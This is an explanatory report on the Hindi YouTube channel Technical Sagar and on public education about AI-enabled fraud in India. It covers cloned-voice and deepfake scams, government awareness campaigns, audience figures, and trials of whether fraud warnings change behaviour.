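# Technical Sagar and public awareness of AI-enabled fraud in Hindi-speaking India

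## The channel, its owner and the frauds at issue

Technical Sagar is a Hindi-language YouTube channel about hacking, online security and internet fraud. Most well-known Indian tech channels review phones or explain apps, so a channel about scams is a natural place to look for public education on AI-enabled fraud. In this type of fraud, a criminal uses artificial intelligence to fake a voice, face, video or message. Indian news outlets have reported such frauds since at least January 2024, and one victim in Bengaluru lost 37.5 million rupees. It is hard to establish how much the channel has done to make Hindi-speaking viewers aware of the danger, partly because very little has been published about the channel.

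### Who runs the channel

The fullest description of Technical Sagar comes from an unsigned blog post, *Top 5 Tech YouTube Channels in India (2023)*. According to the blogger, the owner is Abhishek Sagar, a "white hat" hacker (someone who breaks into computer systems with permission to find their weaknesses). He works from Delhi and started the channel on 20 December 2014. The blogger lists its subjects as cybersecurity, hacking, "tech facts", internet scams and the dark web (sites that ordinary browsers cannot open), and adds that other channels seldom cover scams.

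This blog post is weak evidence. The same blog carries posts on chia seeds and World Mental Health Day, and nothing suggests that the blogger knows Sagar or checked his credentials. The start date and the owner's name are probably reliable, since a blogger can copy them from the channel's profile. The description "white hat hacker" is less reliable, because anyone can use the label. The post does not read like an advertisement, because the blogger praises the channel but tells readers not to buy Sagar's hacking courses.

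Abhishek Sagar is a different person from Sagar Sinha, a finance educator, motivational speaker and business coach whose YouTube channel appears in a profile by the influencer-marketing site Qoruz.

Technical Sagar's individual videos could not be checked, so it is unknown whether the channel has covered deepfakes, voice cloning or other dangers of AI, or what advice it gave. Its general subject doesn't settle this, because a channel can explain stolen passwords without ever mentioning cloned voices. Even a video with "deepfake" in its title might not contain good advice. The blogger's list of subjects does not mention AI, but it dates from 2023, before the Indian cases described below.

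The frauds themselves are better documented. How they work matters when judging a warning about them, because victims can notice that something is wrong at a different point in each one.

### The cloned voice of a relative

Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to produce new speech in that person's voice. According to the *Fraud Alert* column on fake faces in Moneylife, an Indian personal-finance magazine, a criminal needs a few seconds of audio, which he can take from Instagram or YouTube. Software turns the recording into a numerical description of the voice, including its pitch and timbre, and then generates speech to match. The criminal can type the words in advance, or he can speak into a converter that changes his voice into the cloned one as he talks, which lets him answer questions.

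In the traditional "relative in distress" scam, a caller claims to be a family member in trouble and hopes that panic, a bad line and sobbing will disguise the wrong voice. Voice cloning makes this weakest part of the scam more convincing. The caller still describes an emergency, asks for a sum of money, and gives a reason to pay before speaking to anyone else.

Moneylife describes a case from Mumbai that closely follows this pattern. A woman received a WhatsApp voice call from someone who sounded exactly like her nephew. The caller said the police had arrested him after an accident and he needed ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees) immediately for bail. She checked with her family before sending anything and found that the story was false.

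Her impression that the voice was perfect does not prove that a machine produced it. Frightened people are bad at judging voices over a phone, and the scam worked on some victims long before voice cloning existed. The woman in Mumbai did not need to know whether the voice was artificial, because checking with relatives works equally well against a cloned voice and a human mimic.

### Deepfake endorsements and the Bengaluru case

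A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. In investment fraud, the person imitated is usually famous. The criminal does not need to contact victims first, because he can publish an advertisement and wait for them to respond.

According to Moneylife's *Fraud Alert* column on YouTube scams, fraudsters take official video of an event, replace the sound and use AI to match the speaker's mouth to the new words. The setting, the clothes and most of the picture are authentic, which is much of the reason the result convinces people. Some videos carry a QR code that leads to a professional-looking web page. The column also cites the antivirus company Avast on a cryptocurrency scam built around a SpaceX test flight, in which attackers reused an official company video and hijacked YouTube channels with tens of millions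 of subscribers. Viewers could therefore see the scam on a channel they already followed, on the same platform where Technical Sagar publishes.

In India the video often arrives as a paid advertisement. *AI Powered Celebrity Impersonation Scams*, a report by the security company RedHunt Labs, traces one such operation. Advertisers with names such as "NewsToday" and "Indianews" bought space on Facebook and Instagram for invented news about prominent Indians. Users who clicked landed on a fake copy of a news site such as NDTV or India Today. To get past Facebook's automated review, the advertisers displayed an Amazon link that led elsewhere, and they ran each advertisement only briefly. RedHunt Labs sells security services and has an interest in making threats look sophisticated, but its account is plausible because the tricks it describes are common in advertising.

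Fraudsters use deepfakes of politicians as well as film stars. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Falsely Show Indian Leaders Endorsing Fraudulent Investment Schemes* (2025) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents, which the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compiles from press reports. One of the reports used for this entry, from July 2025, concerns a supposed scheme by Prime Minister Narendra Modi that would pay ₹1.25 lakh a day in profit. The government denied that the scheme existed.

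After the advertisement, the fraud depends on people who talk to the victim. Rahul Adhikari, of the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts, reported that the organisation approached six channels connected with deepfake investment videos and that five replied, through WhatsApp or Telegram. The people who answered sent bogus identification and promised returns of up to five times the investment. They said the money would go into Bitcoin and gave account identifiers for UPI, India's system for instant bank payments. When Logically Facts asked about the deepfakes, one of them blocked the enquirer, and the others denied posting the videos or stopped answering.

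A 2025 case from Bengaluru shows the whole sequence. The Logical Indian's *Bengaluru Woman Duped of ₹3.75 Crore in Deepfake Scam* describes how a 57-year-old woman saw a deepfake video of Sadhguru, a spiritual leader with a very large following, promoting a sham stock-trading platform. She did not know that such videos could be made. Fake trading tutorials followed, and between 25 February and 23 April she put in ₹3.75 crore (37.5 million rupees, or somewhat over 400,000 US dollars).

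The fraud lasted about eight weeks, and a single video does not keep someone paying for that long. The deepfake lent Sadhguru's reputation to a platform that she would otherwise have had no reason to trust, and the tutorials then made investing feel like a skill she was learning. Knowing about deepfakes could have stopped her at the first step. After that, she would have needed to know how sham trading platforms operate and how to check whether a broker is registered, which a warning only about fake faces would not have covered.

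The Logical Indian reported the case as an allegation and said the police were trying to freeze the money. OECD's *Bengaluru Woman Defrauded of Rs 3.75 Crore by AI-Generated Deepfake Video*, listed in September 2025, gives the same age, sum and sequence of events and describes the police as still investigating. It adds little independent evidence, since its summary is AI-generated and draws on press coverage. Neither account establishes how far the video persuaded her, compared with the people who taught her to trade.

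The Quint, an Indian news site, advises readers to spot fakes by watching for sound that does not match the lips, odd facial expressions and glitches. Moneylife, however, describes fakes that combine real footage with altered sound, which an untrained eye struggles to catch. Moneylife's view looks like the safer basis for public advice, because visible flaws come from poor tools or careless work, and the tools keep improving. Viewers who have learned to look for glitches may also trust a fake that has none.

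### The impersonated video call

A video call was long a sensible way to check a suspicious voice call, but deepfakes have made it less reliable. A fraudster can run software between his camera and the calling app that makes another person's face follow his movements. A cruder method is to play a prepared clip into the call, then blame the connection and hang up before the victim can ask many questions.

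OECD's *Deepfake video scam impersonates Sonu Sood to extort money* (2024) describes a case from January 2024 in which someone used a deepfake of the Bollywood actor on a video call with a family seeking help with medical treatment. The impersonator promised aid and tried to get money out of them. Sood exposed the scam on social media and warned his followers. He is well known in India for charity, which made the offer believable, and a family that needs money for treatment has strong reasons to want such an offer to be true.

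Fraudsters also impersonate employers. In a second case from Moneylife, a man received a call that appeared to come from his boss. He contacted his actual boss and learned that the call was a deepfake. Like the Mumbai woman, he avoided the fraud by reaching the supposed caller another way. That is far harder when the supposed caller is a film star, because an ordinary family has no number for him.

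### Why digital arrest is a separate category

Digital arrest is a fraud in which callers posing as police or officials keep a victim on a call and demand money. Typically the caller claims to have found drugs in a parcel or criminal money in an account linked to the victim's name. The caller then switches to video, where a man in uniform sits in front of what looks like a police station. The callers order the victim to stay on camera and tell nobody, sometimes for days, and press for a transfer to prove innocence or avoid jail, although Indian law does not provide for arrest by video call.

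None of this requires AI. A costume, a forged identity card and a confident manner are enough, and the victim has usually never met the supposed officer, so there is no familiar face or voice to copy. AI-enabled fraud is defined by the tool used, and digital arrest by the story told and the way the victim is controlled. A case can be both, for instance if the criminals use AI to imitate a known official. The Mumbai call involved a cloned voice and an invented arrest, but it was not a digital arrest, because the caller posed as the prisoner and nobody held the woman on the line.

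This distinction affects both loss estimates and public advice. Adding all digital arrest losses to a total for AI-enabled fraud overstates AI's role. Viewers taught to look for poor lip-sync will not spot a fraud committed by a real man in a hired uniform. They need to know that the police do not work this way and that hanging up is safe.

### Two meanings of AI safety awareness

"AI safety awareness" can mean public knowledge of how criminals use AI, which fits all the cases above. AI researchers more often use "safety" to refer to wider risks, including the possibility that people lose control of very capable systems. In the Sadhguru fraud, the user caused the harm with software that did exactly what the user wanted, whereas loss of control means that a system acts against the intentions of the people who built it or run it.

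Learning to check a suspicious call by ringing a nephew back on his usual number does not teach someone whether developers can control their AI systems. A reader who knows that debate well may still be deceived by a cloned voice asking for bail money. A family can protect itself against voice cloning immediately, whereas controlling advanced systems is a task for developers and governments.

Official labels do not consistently distinguish the two. The OECD entry on the Bengaluru case lists "Safety" among the principles at stake, but its entry on the fake endorsements by Indian leaders, a fraud of the same type, omits it. A claim that a YouTube channel raises awareness of AI safety therefore means little until someone specifies the harm. No Technical Sagar video has been verified, so there is no basis yet for crediting the channel with raising awareness of either kind.

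## Reach compared with other creators and government campaigns

Technical Sagar is a large YouTube channel, but not one of India's largest Hindi tech channels. The blog post *Top 5 Tech YouTube Channels in India (2023)* lists it with 2.96 million subscribers in 2023, about 13% of Technical Guruji's 22.9 million. It lists Technology Gyan with more than 13 million and Trakin Tech with more than 9 million. Technical Sagar was the smallest of the five channels on the list, which omits some larger ones. TechBar, for instance, had 5.19 million subscribers in November 2024, according to vidIQ's *TechBar YouTube Channel Stats* (2024).

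The latest subscriber count found for Technical Sagar is from 2023, so a same-date comparison is possible only for that year. Technical Guruji had 23.7 million subscribers on 2 November 2026, according to vidIQ's *Technical Guruji YouTube Stats* (2026), and Technology Gyan had 15.3 million in June 2025, according to vidIQ's *Technology Gyan YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). Technical Sagar may also have grown since 2023, so comparing its old count with these could understate its relative reach. Growth is unlikely to have changed the ranking, however, since even double its 2023 count would be only a quarter of Technical Guruji's.

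A channel's absence from vidIQ's *Top 100 Technology YouTube Channels* is weak evidence about its size. The list shows 19 channels, including Technical Guruji, Trakin Tech and Tech Burner but not Technical Sagar. It also omits Technology Gyan, which has 15 million subscribers, probably because vidIQ files it under "Lifestyle".

Three million subscribers is a lot for an Indian YouTube channel. YouTube (2025) reported that over 100 million Indian channels had uploaded something in the past year and that more than 15,000 of them had passed one million subscribers, or about one in 6,700. Those figures could justify calling Technical Sagar "one of India's biggest channels", but a comparison with the leading Hindi tech channels would not.

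### Why subscribers are not viewers

A subscriber is an account whose owner chose at some point to follow a channel. New videos appear in that person's subscriptions feed, but by default YouTube sends notifications only for a channel's highlights, according to Google's *Subscribe to YouTube channels*. The count still includes people who have lost interest, stopped using their account or followed hundreds of other channels. YouTube also shortens the public count, according to Google's *Check your YouTube subscriber count*, so small gains and losses at a big channel do not show.

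Technical Guruji shows how widely subscriber counts and views can differ. Its subscriber count stayed at 23.7 million from the end of March to the end of September 2026, while its monthly views rose from 8.1 million in March to 32.6 million in September. Its newest video on 2 November had about 31,000 views after ten hours, or roughly one for every 770 subscribers. Ten hours is a short time, and the video had started more slowly than the previous four, but a warning in it would have reached only a tiny share of the channel's subscribers that day.

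A smaller channel can match a larger one in views. Technology Gyan received about 16.3 million views in the 30 days to 23 June 2025, while Technical Guruji, with about 50% more subscribers, received 16.7 million in October 2026.

View counts also overstate the number of people reached, since one enthusiast who watches ten videos adds ten views, and many views come from people who never subscribed. Video length matters when comparing channels, too. Manoj Saru, who owns Technology Gyan, has a second channel under his own name, where videos average 1.25 minutes. vidIQ's *Manoj Saru YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) lists 2.57 billion views for it, against 1.54 billion for Technology Gyan, whose videos average about 12.5 minutes. In a one-minute clip, a creator can tell viewers to hang up and ring back, but has much less time to explain a sham trading platform of the kind that took money from the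 Bengaluru woman for eight weeks.

There are no view figures for Technical Sagar. If it drew as many views per subscriber as Technical Guruji did in its worst and best months of 2026, its 2.96 million subscribers would produce between one and four million views a month. This is a guess, because a channel about scams may hold its audience better or worse than one about phones. The estimate also covers all of the channel's videos, and the share that deals with AI-enabled fraud is unknown.

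### Other creators and the specialists

Gaurav Chaudhary, who runs Technical Guruji from Dubai, is the obvious comparison among general tech creators. He mostly reviews gadgets and reports tech news in Hindi. The title of his video of 1 November 2026, for example, lists a computer game, a tablet and folding phones. That is only one of his 6,397 videos, and some of the others may well deal with scams, but none on voice cloning or deepfakes has been identified. His potential contribution is still large, because a single warning from him could reach people who would never look for a channel about hacking.

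Grynow, an influencer-marketing agency, puts Technical Guruji first in a list of tech channels it recommends to brands, and suggests using such creators to publicise product launches and answer buyers' doubts. A creator in this market has little commercial reason to make a video about fraud unless it draws viewers. Technical Sagar has much more commercial reason to cover fraud, because scams are its subject and its owner sells hacking courses. He benefits if viewers come to believe that staying safe takes technical skill, although there is no evidence that this has affected his advice.

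Cybercrime specialists have a better claim to expertise but, judging by public figures, smaller audiences. One of them, Amit Dubey, addresses the general public. The speaker agency engage4more, which promotes him, describes him as a cybercrime investigator, author, radio host and ethical hacker. The agency has an interest in flattering him and gives no audience figures. Radio could bring him listeners whom YouTube does not reach, but it is not established what he has told them about AI-enabled fraud. Rakshit Tandon, a cybersecurity trainer, and Triveni Singh, a former police officer, also speak publicly about cybercrime, and a full comparison would need to include their work.

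*Guardians of the Grid*, an article from the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, describes more than 1,000 "digital ambassadors" whom the Nasscom Foundation and the company DXC Technology support in poorer districts. They help women use social media for business and also spread some awareness of online dangers. Teaching neighbours will never produce high view counts, but the ambassadors can answer questions and reach people who do not watch tech videos.

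### The caller tune

The government can reach the public in ways no creator can. One was a recorded warning, known in India as a caller tune, that phone users heard before their calls connected. On 18 December 2024 the telecom department ordered operators to play these warnings 8 to 10 times a day for three months, according to The Week's *DoT orders telcos to play cybercrime awareness caller tune* (2024). The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), under the Home Ministry, supplied the recordings. Star of Mysore's *Echo of rise in ‘digital arrest’ cases* (2024) reported that operators were to use each subscriber's preferred regional language.

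The best-known version featured the Bollywood actor Amitabh Bachchan. It lasted 40 seconds and told people not to give strangers their one-time passwords, identity details or bank information, according to Punekar News' *Govt Ends Amitabh Bachchan’s Cyber Crime Caller Tune After Public Backlash* (2025). At 8 to 10 plays a day, that is five to seven minutes of warnings.

*Amitabh Bachchan's Cyber Crime Awareness Caller Tune REMOVED From Today* (Sharma, 2025) describes growing frustration on social media with the caller tune, and Punekar News mentions fears that it delayed emergency calls. The government withdrew it on 26 June 2025. Punekar News presents the withdrawal as a response to the complaints, whereas Storyboard18 cites a government source who said only that the campaign had ended. Both accounts may be right. The caller tune had by then run for six months, twice as long as the original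 order required.

Reports also differ on when the campaign began. Punekar News gives September 2024, but ministers have told parliament that it started on 19 December, the day after the telecom order, which is probably the more reliable date. The confusion may come from Bachchan's earlier decision to join I4C's wider campaign, which The Tribune covered in *Govt ropes in Amitabh Bachchan for anti-cyber crime efforts*.

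The caller tune probably reached more people than all Hindi tech channels combined, including people with no interest in online security. That matters because people who choose to watch videos about hacking are probably more alert to fraud than average. But Bachchan's recorded message was about passwords and bank details. The caller in the Mumbai voice-cloning case asked for neither, so someone who followed the advice could still have paid.

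### The Prime Minister, CyberDost and the helpline

Narendra Modi spoke about digital arrest on 27 October 2024 in *Mann Ki Baat*, his monthly radio programme, according to a minister's reply in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, reported by Ommcom News. The minister also listed newspaper advertisements, announcements in metro stations and trains, and special programmes on public radio. The campaign targeted a fraud that often involves no AI, so it is only indirectly relevant to voice cloning and deepfakes, although learning to distrust urgent demands for money helps against all three.

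I4C's own social media accounts, named CyberDost ("cyber friend"), are on X, Facebook, Instagram and Telegram, according to The Morung Express' *Steps taken for cybercrime awareness, government tells Lok Sabha*. In January 2025, I4C also released advertisements with Bachchan and the cast of *Panchayat*, a popular streaming series. afaqs! describes one in which a character takes a call from a fake bank representative selling an investment.

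The official campaigns repeatedly direct people to 1930, the national helpline for online financial fraud. Singh (2026), in *Amit Shah orders AI upgrade for cybercrime helpline*, explains that the line is free, runs day and night and works with a reporting website, so that banks and police can freeze the accounts that received the money. The service depends on speed, but Singh notes that victims often report late because the process is complicated or not available in their language. In June 2026 Home Minister Amit Shah asked officials to add more languages.

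In *Cyber Awareness Pulse* (2025), an October 2025 poll on MyGov, the government's public-participation website, 85% of respondents said they knew the cybercrime helpline number and 38% said they followed CyberDost. These figures are nearly worthless as estimates for India because MyGov gives no sample size, anyone could vote, and people who answer a cyber-awareness poll on a government site are not typical. The helpline question also printed the number, "1930", in its "Yes" option. One result favours creators, with 60% preferring to learn about online safety from social media and only 5% from television or radio. An online poll will exaggerate that gap, but the preference is very likely real among younger users.

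People can report suspected fraud through the telecom ministry's app, Sanchar Saathi. It had 14 million downloads by 3 December 2025, and users were reporting about 2,000 fraud incidents a day, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Government removes mandatory pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025). Downloads, like subscriptions, overstate use because many people install an app and forget it, so the daily reports are better evidence.

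### Training and warnings about AI

The IT ministry's Information Security Education and Awareness project (ISEA) works on a smaller scale and in more depth. It had held 6,650 workshops for over 1.137 million participants when a minister answered a parliamentary question in 2026, according to Kashmir Life's *Centre Conducted 6,650 Cyber Security Workshops, Reached Over 11.37 Lakh People*. That is an average of about 170 people per workshop. The total is well below Technical Sagar's subscriber count, but it counts people who attended a workshop. They include students, teachers, police and officials as well as the general public.

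ISEA also distributes material in several languages. One Hindi slide deck, Harpreet Bawa's *नेटवर्क सुरक्षा की मूल बातें* ("The basics of network security"), compares protecting a device to locking the doors of a house. It begins with a student's stolen gaming account, a teacher's hacked email and a parent's fraudulent bank message. These are sensible examples for beginners, and none requires AI.

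Official warnings specifically about AI-enabled fraud are easier to find in 2026. In June the Rajasthan Police described deepfake videos of well-known investors that lead people into WhatsApp or Telegram groups and then to fake trading apps. The apps display profits but block withdrawals. IANS's *AI Deepfakes & Fake Investment Apps* (2026) reports that the police advise people to install apps only from official stores and report fraud at once to 1930. They also advise checking that the seller is registered with SEBI, India's securities regulator, which the Bengaluru victim needed to do.

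I4C issued its own advisory the same month, mainly for banks. The Pioneer's *Centre warns of AI-driven cyber fraud threats targeting financial systems, issues advisory* (2026) describes how fraudsters persuade people to blink, turn their heads or speak on camera, then use the recordings to make deepfakes that pass a bank's identity checks. Prokerala's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026) adds that the pretext can be a fake online job interview. The fraudsters show the deepfake to the bank, so the victim may never see it.

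The table sets the main creators and campaigns side by side.

| Source of advice | Audience | Languages | Advice on fraud | Authority | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Sagar | 2.96 million subscribers in 2023; views unknown | Hindi | Covers scams; specific advice unverified | Owner's reputation as an ethical hacker | Sells hacking courses |
| Technical Guruji | 23.7 million subscribers; 16.7 million views in October 2026 | Hindi | Mostly gadgets; no advice on AI-enabled fraud identified | Fame as a reviewer | Advertising and brand deals |
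| Amit Dubey | Unknown | Not established | Cybercrime; advice on AI not established | Work as an investigator | Paid talks and books |
| Caller tune | Phone subscribers nationwide, December 2024 to June 2025 | Regional languages | Keep passwords and bank details private | Home Ministry and Bachchan | None for the government |
| CyberDost and 1930 | Follower counts unknown | Several; minister wants more on 1930 | Recognise fraud and report it quickly | Home Ministry | None |
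| ISEA | 1.137 million workshop participants | Several, including Hindi | Basic protection of accounts and devices | IT ministry | None |
| Rajasthan Police advisory | Unknown | Not established | Check SEBI registration; use official app stores; call 1930 | State police | None |

An awareness campaign that relies on the authority of a famous face, such as Modi's or Bachchan's, is vulnerable because deepfakes can copy that face. Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026) reports that in October 2026 fraudsters were running deepfake advertisements of the Prime Minister and chief ministers on Facebook and Instagram to promote invented welfare schemes. A short, fixed phone number is harder to counterfeit, provided people remember it and do not use a different number given in a fraudulent advertisement.

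### Spotting a fake or checking the caller

The two main kinds of advice about AI-enabled fraud are detection advice, which teaches people to examine the voice or picture for signs of a fake, and verification advice, which teaches them to check the story through a channel the caller does not control.

Vikaspedia, a government-backed information portal, suggests checking for a faked video call by asking the person to wave a hand in front of their face. The advice is technically sound because face-swapping software tracks the position of the eyes, nose and mouth and draws another face over them. When a hand covers some of those features, weak software loses track of them, and the false face may smear or slip for a moment.

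The test works only while the software has this flaw, so a clean picture is weak evidence that the caller is real. The fraudster can also refuse to wave. I4C's advisory also gives reason for caution about movement tests in general. If deepfakes can get through banks' automated checks, which often ask for a blink or a turn of the head, a frightened relative looking at a small screen should not expect to do better. People who come to see these movements as a normal security step may also perform them more readily when a fraudster asks.

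Calling a nephew back on his saved number works no matter how well his voice is imitated. The advice also suits people who know nothing about AI, and it fits in a 40-second recording.

Calling back helps only if the number comes from the person's own contacts or another independent source, not from the caller. If a criminal has taken over the nephew's WhatsApp account, calling back through WhatsApp may reach the criminal, so an ordinary phone call or a call to another relative is safer. The nephew may not answer, and panic makes it hard to wait.

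Other frauds need different checks based on the same principle. For an investment advertisement, the check is to search SEBI's register without using the advertiser's link, since a fraudster can quote a genuine firm's registration number. For a call from a supposed police officer, it is to hang up and call 1930 or a local police station. In a digital arrest, the callers forbid the victim to do either, so the advice has to tell people that they may disobey.

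## Whether warnings change what people do

A warning from Technical Sagar can protect someone only if they see the video, understand the advice, remember it when a fraudster calls, and then act differently, for example by hanging up and ringing the supposed caller back. If half of viewers understood the advice, half of those remembered it at the right moment, and half of those acted on it, the video would change the behaviour of one viewer in eight. These fractions are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also leaves out people who would have been careful anyway. The Mumbai woman who checked the story about her nephew, for example, may never have watched a video about voice cloning.

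### From watching to acting

View counts are evidence only of whether people saw the video. They include viewers who leave after the dramatic story but before the advice. The private analytics YouTube gives creators are better evidence because they show when viewers stop watching.

A researcher could measure understanding by quizzing people after the video and comparing them with similar people who had watched something else. Testing memory would require quizzing them again weeks later, ideally without notice and under some stress, because people who can recite a rule when calm may forget it when they hear a familiar voice crying on the phone. The best evidence of changed behaviour would come from bank records, or from simulated scam calls to people who had agreed to take part in a study. Nobody appears to have published any such evidence about Technical Sagar, so the case for its influence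 has to rely on experiments with other lessons and warnings.

### Training against misinformation in India

The largest Indian experiments concern false news. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (2020), Guess, Lerner and colleagues tested short written tips for spotting false stories, modelled on a campaign that had run in 14 countries. They measured "discernment", the gap between people's accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines. The tips widened that gap by 26.5% in a nationally representative American sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India. Readers also became somewhat more doubtful of mainstream headlines, though the effect on false ones was larger.

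In India, the improvement had disappeared when the researchers retested people several weeks later. In a separate, largely rural sample in northern India, the tips had no effect. The experiment cannot isolate the cause, because the rural participants were less educated, used social media far less and received the tips face to face. Technical Sagar's viewers are all online and probably fall somewhere between the two Indian samples.

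*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) reports a field experiment with 1,224 people in Bihar, a poor and mostly rural northern state, during the 2019 national election. Trainers spent about an hour with each participant in the treatment group, showing them how to verify a story. On average, even this much training did not make participants better at identifying misinformation. Supporters of the ruling party became worse at it when the false story suited their side.

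A much longer course, also in Bihar, did work. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run with a state agency in 583 villages, with about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18. Over 14 weeks, pupils in the treatment villages had four 90-minute classes on health misinformation, with homework in between, while those in the other villages had classes in conversational English. The course improved discernment by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to roughly the 63rd.

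Four months later the researchers tested 2,059 of the pupils again and still found an improvement of 0.26 standard deviations. The pupils also judged political news better, though the course never covered it, and their parents had improved too. But the course had no overall effect on what pupils did to counter misinformation, although boys became more willing to make some sacrifice to do so. Six hours of teaching by an instructor, spread over months and backed by the state, changed judgement more reliably than behaviour, and a ten-minute video provides far less instruction.

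### How much of this applies to fraud

The findings on teaching probably carry over best to fraud. The effects of short lessons fade, repetition helps, and a format that suits educated internet users may fail with other audiences. The pupils' improvement on political stories suggests that people can apply a general habit of checking to new subjects, although both subjects were news.

Other findings apply less well to fraud. Party loyalty helps explain why some people in Badrinathan's experiment resisted the training, but few people have a political reason to believe a caller who wants bail money, so teaching people to spot fraud may be easier in that respect than teaching them to judge headlines. It is harder in another respect, because a fraudster can hear doubt in someone's voice and change his story. None of these experiments put participants under that kind of pressure.

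The tasks also differ, because misinformation training teaches people to judge whether something is true, while calling back requires no such judgement. A warning about voice cloning could therefore work even if it did not make people better at telling true from false. The Indian results are a reason for caution about one-off videos, but they do not predict how well a simple instruction to call back would work.

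### Trials of fraud warnings

Tests of fraud education are scarcer. In one of the most careful, *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,976 adults in the United States to watch a three-minute video, read a text with the same content, or receive no lesson. The lesson covered five common sales techniques in investment fraud, including promises of very high returns, false expertise and artificial urgency.

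Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in several offers. The average rating for the fraudulent offers was 5.41 without a lesson, 3.21 after the video and 3.03 after the text, a reduction of about 40%. Interest in a genuine investment fell much less, so the lesson had not simply made people wary of all investments.

Six months later, the effect of a single lesson had disappeared. People who had seen only the video averaged 5.7 for interest in the fraudulent offers, compared with 5.8 for people who had received no lesson. Half of the people who had received a lesson were also assigned a reminder after three months, in the format they had not yet seen. Among those assigned a reminder, interest in the fraudulent offers was 9.5% lower than among people who had received no lesson. This effect was real but small, and they still found the fraudulent offers more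 attractive than the genuine ones.

The reminder had no detectable effect on the third of participants with the lowest financial literacy, or on the third with the lowest cognitive test scores. The experiment also measured intentions rather than actions, because participants had to assume they had money to invest. A questionnaire cannot reproduce the weeks of coaching that the Bengaluru victim received, or the prospect of losing real savings.

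In principle, these results favour a channel over a single video. A subscriber who watches a scam video every few weeks gets something like the reminder, whereas someone who sees one clip will probably forget it. It is unknown how many of Technical Sagar's viewers return often enough to benefit.

*ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025), the Indian trial closest to this question, involved 3,000 people. One group spent about 15 minutes playing a mobile game that simulates scams and explains the manipulation in each. A second group spent about 10 minutes watching five short awareness videos and reading safety tips. The third played a simple game unrelated to fraud. Everyone judged five scams and five genuine offers before and after their activity.

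Players of the scam game improved most. Roy and colleagues describe the game's effect as moderate and the effect of the videos and tips as smaller. After 21 days the players were still better at identifying scams than at the start. Both kinds of training initially made people more suspicious of genuine offers such as cashback, but this suspicion had worn off by the follow-up.

The trial probably makes videos look worse than they are. The researchers based both their game and their test on the same 31 accounts from victims, so players practised on material similar to the test. The awareness group's written tips, taken from India's central bank, covered padlock symbols, passwords and antivirus software, which offer little help against a fake job offer or a bogus investment. A video that explained those frauds directly might have done better. The researchers also did not retest the people who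 had played the unrelated game, so part of the lasting improvement could come from taking the test more than once.

The scam game relies on "inoculation", which means showing people a weakened form of a manipulative message and explaining the trick. This approach has a mixed record. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that a well-known inoculation game helped people tell true Indian headlines from false ones.

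Roy and colleagues argue for teaching people about general manipulation techniques, because individual scams go out of date, but there is some evidence for specific warnings too. Burke and colleagues cite an American experiment in which past fraud victims received a phone call warning them about particular scams. Two to four weeks later, they were better at resisting telephone sales schemes, especially the one they had been warned about. A creator's video about one voice-cloning case may therefore protect people best against calls that follow the same script.

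Few studies deal with AI-enabled fraud or with decisions made under pressure. *ImmuniFraug* (2026) describes training in which undergraduates face simulated scams that adapt to their replies. Participants reported being more vigilant towards AI-generated fraud and felt that the exercise tested their decisions under stress. These reports are encouraging, but the students knew that no relative was in danger. In *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024) found that timely lessons improved Nigerian small-business owners' knowledge and their trust in digital financial services, also in a laboratory setting.

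Evidence from real encounters with fraud has a different weakness. In *Exposed to Scams*, a survey by the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity, 23% of the people whom fraudsters had approached lost money, and those who already knew about scams were less susceptible. Awareness may have protected them, but they may also have been more cautious or better educated, and a survey cannot easily separate these explanations.

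No known trial has tested a Hindi YouTube warning about fraud. Based on evidence from other formats, one good video would probably make viewers better at recognising the fraud it describes for a few weeks after watching it. It is unclear whether they would hang up on a convincing call.

### Why national totals cannot settle the matter

National fraud figures have mostly risen, though one might expect them to fall if warnings worked. The best-known figure is probably a double count. Shekhar's *Securing Your Devices*, a presentation from the government computing centre C-DAC, gives 3.64 million reported financial fraud cases in 2024, up about 49% from 2.44 million in 2023. The 2024 figure matches a ministerial reply in The Week's *Citizens lost over Rs 22 845 crore to cyber criminals in 2024* (2025).

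Inc42's *Indians Lost INR 22,845 Cr To Cyber Fraud In 2024* splits the total of about 3.64 million complaints into 1.918 million on the national cybercrime portal and 1.718 million in the system that alerts banks so that they can freeze money. But complaints to the portal or the 1930 helpline pass automatically into the bank-alert system, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Recovery and Refund of Defrauded Amounts* (2026), and Industrial Economist's *Big surge in cyber fraud complaints* treats the smaller number as part of the larger one. The better estimate for 2024 is therefore about 1.92 million complaints, roughly half the combined total. That is up 46% from 1.31 million, nearly the same growth rate as with the double count.

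The table uses the portal series for 2021 to 2025 from Millennium Post's *MHA over Rs 8189 crore in cyber frauds averted* and the 2026 figures from Outlook Money's *Cyber Fraud Complaints Continue To Rise; Maharashtra Records Highest Losses*. The last column is losses divided by complaints.

| Period | Complaints | Reported losses (billion rupees) | Average per complaint (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
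| 2021 | 262,000 | 5.5 | 21,000 |
| 2022 | 694,000 | 22.9 | 33,000 |
| 2023 | 1.31 million | 74.7 | 57,000 |
| 2024 | 1.92 million | 228.5 | 119,000 |
| 2025 | 2.40 million | 225.0 | 94,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 1.27 million | 101.8 | 80,000 |

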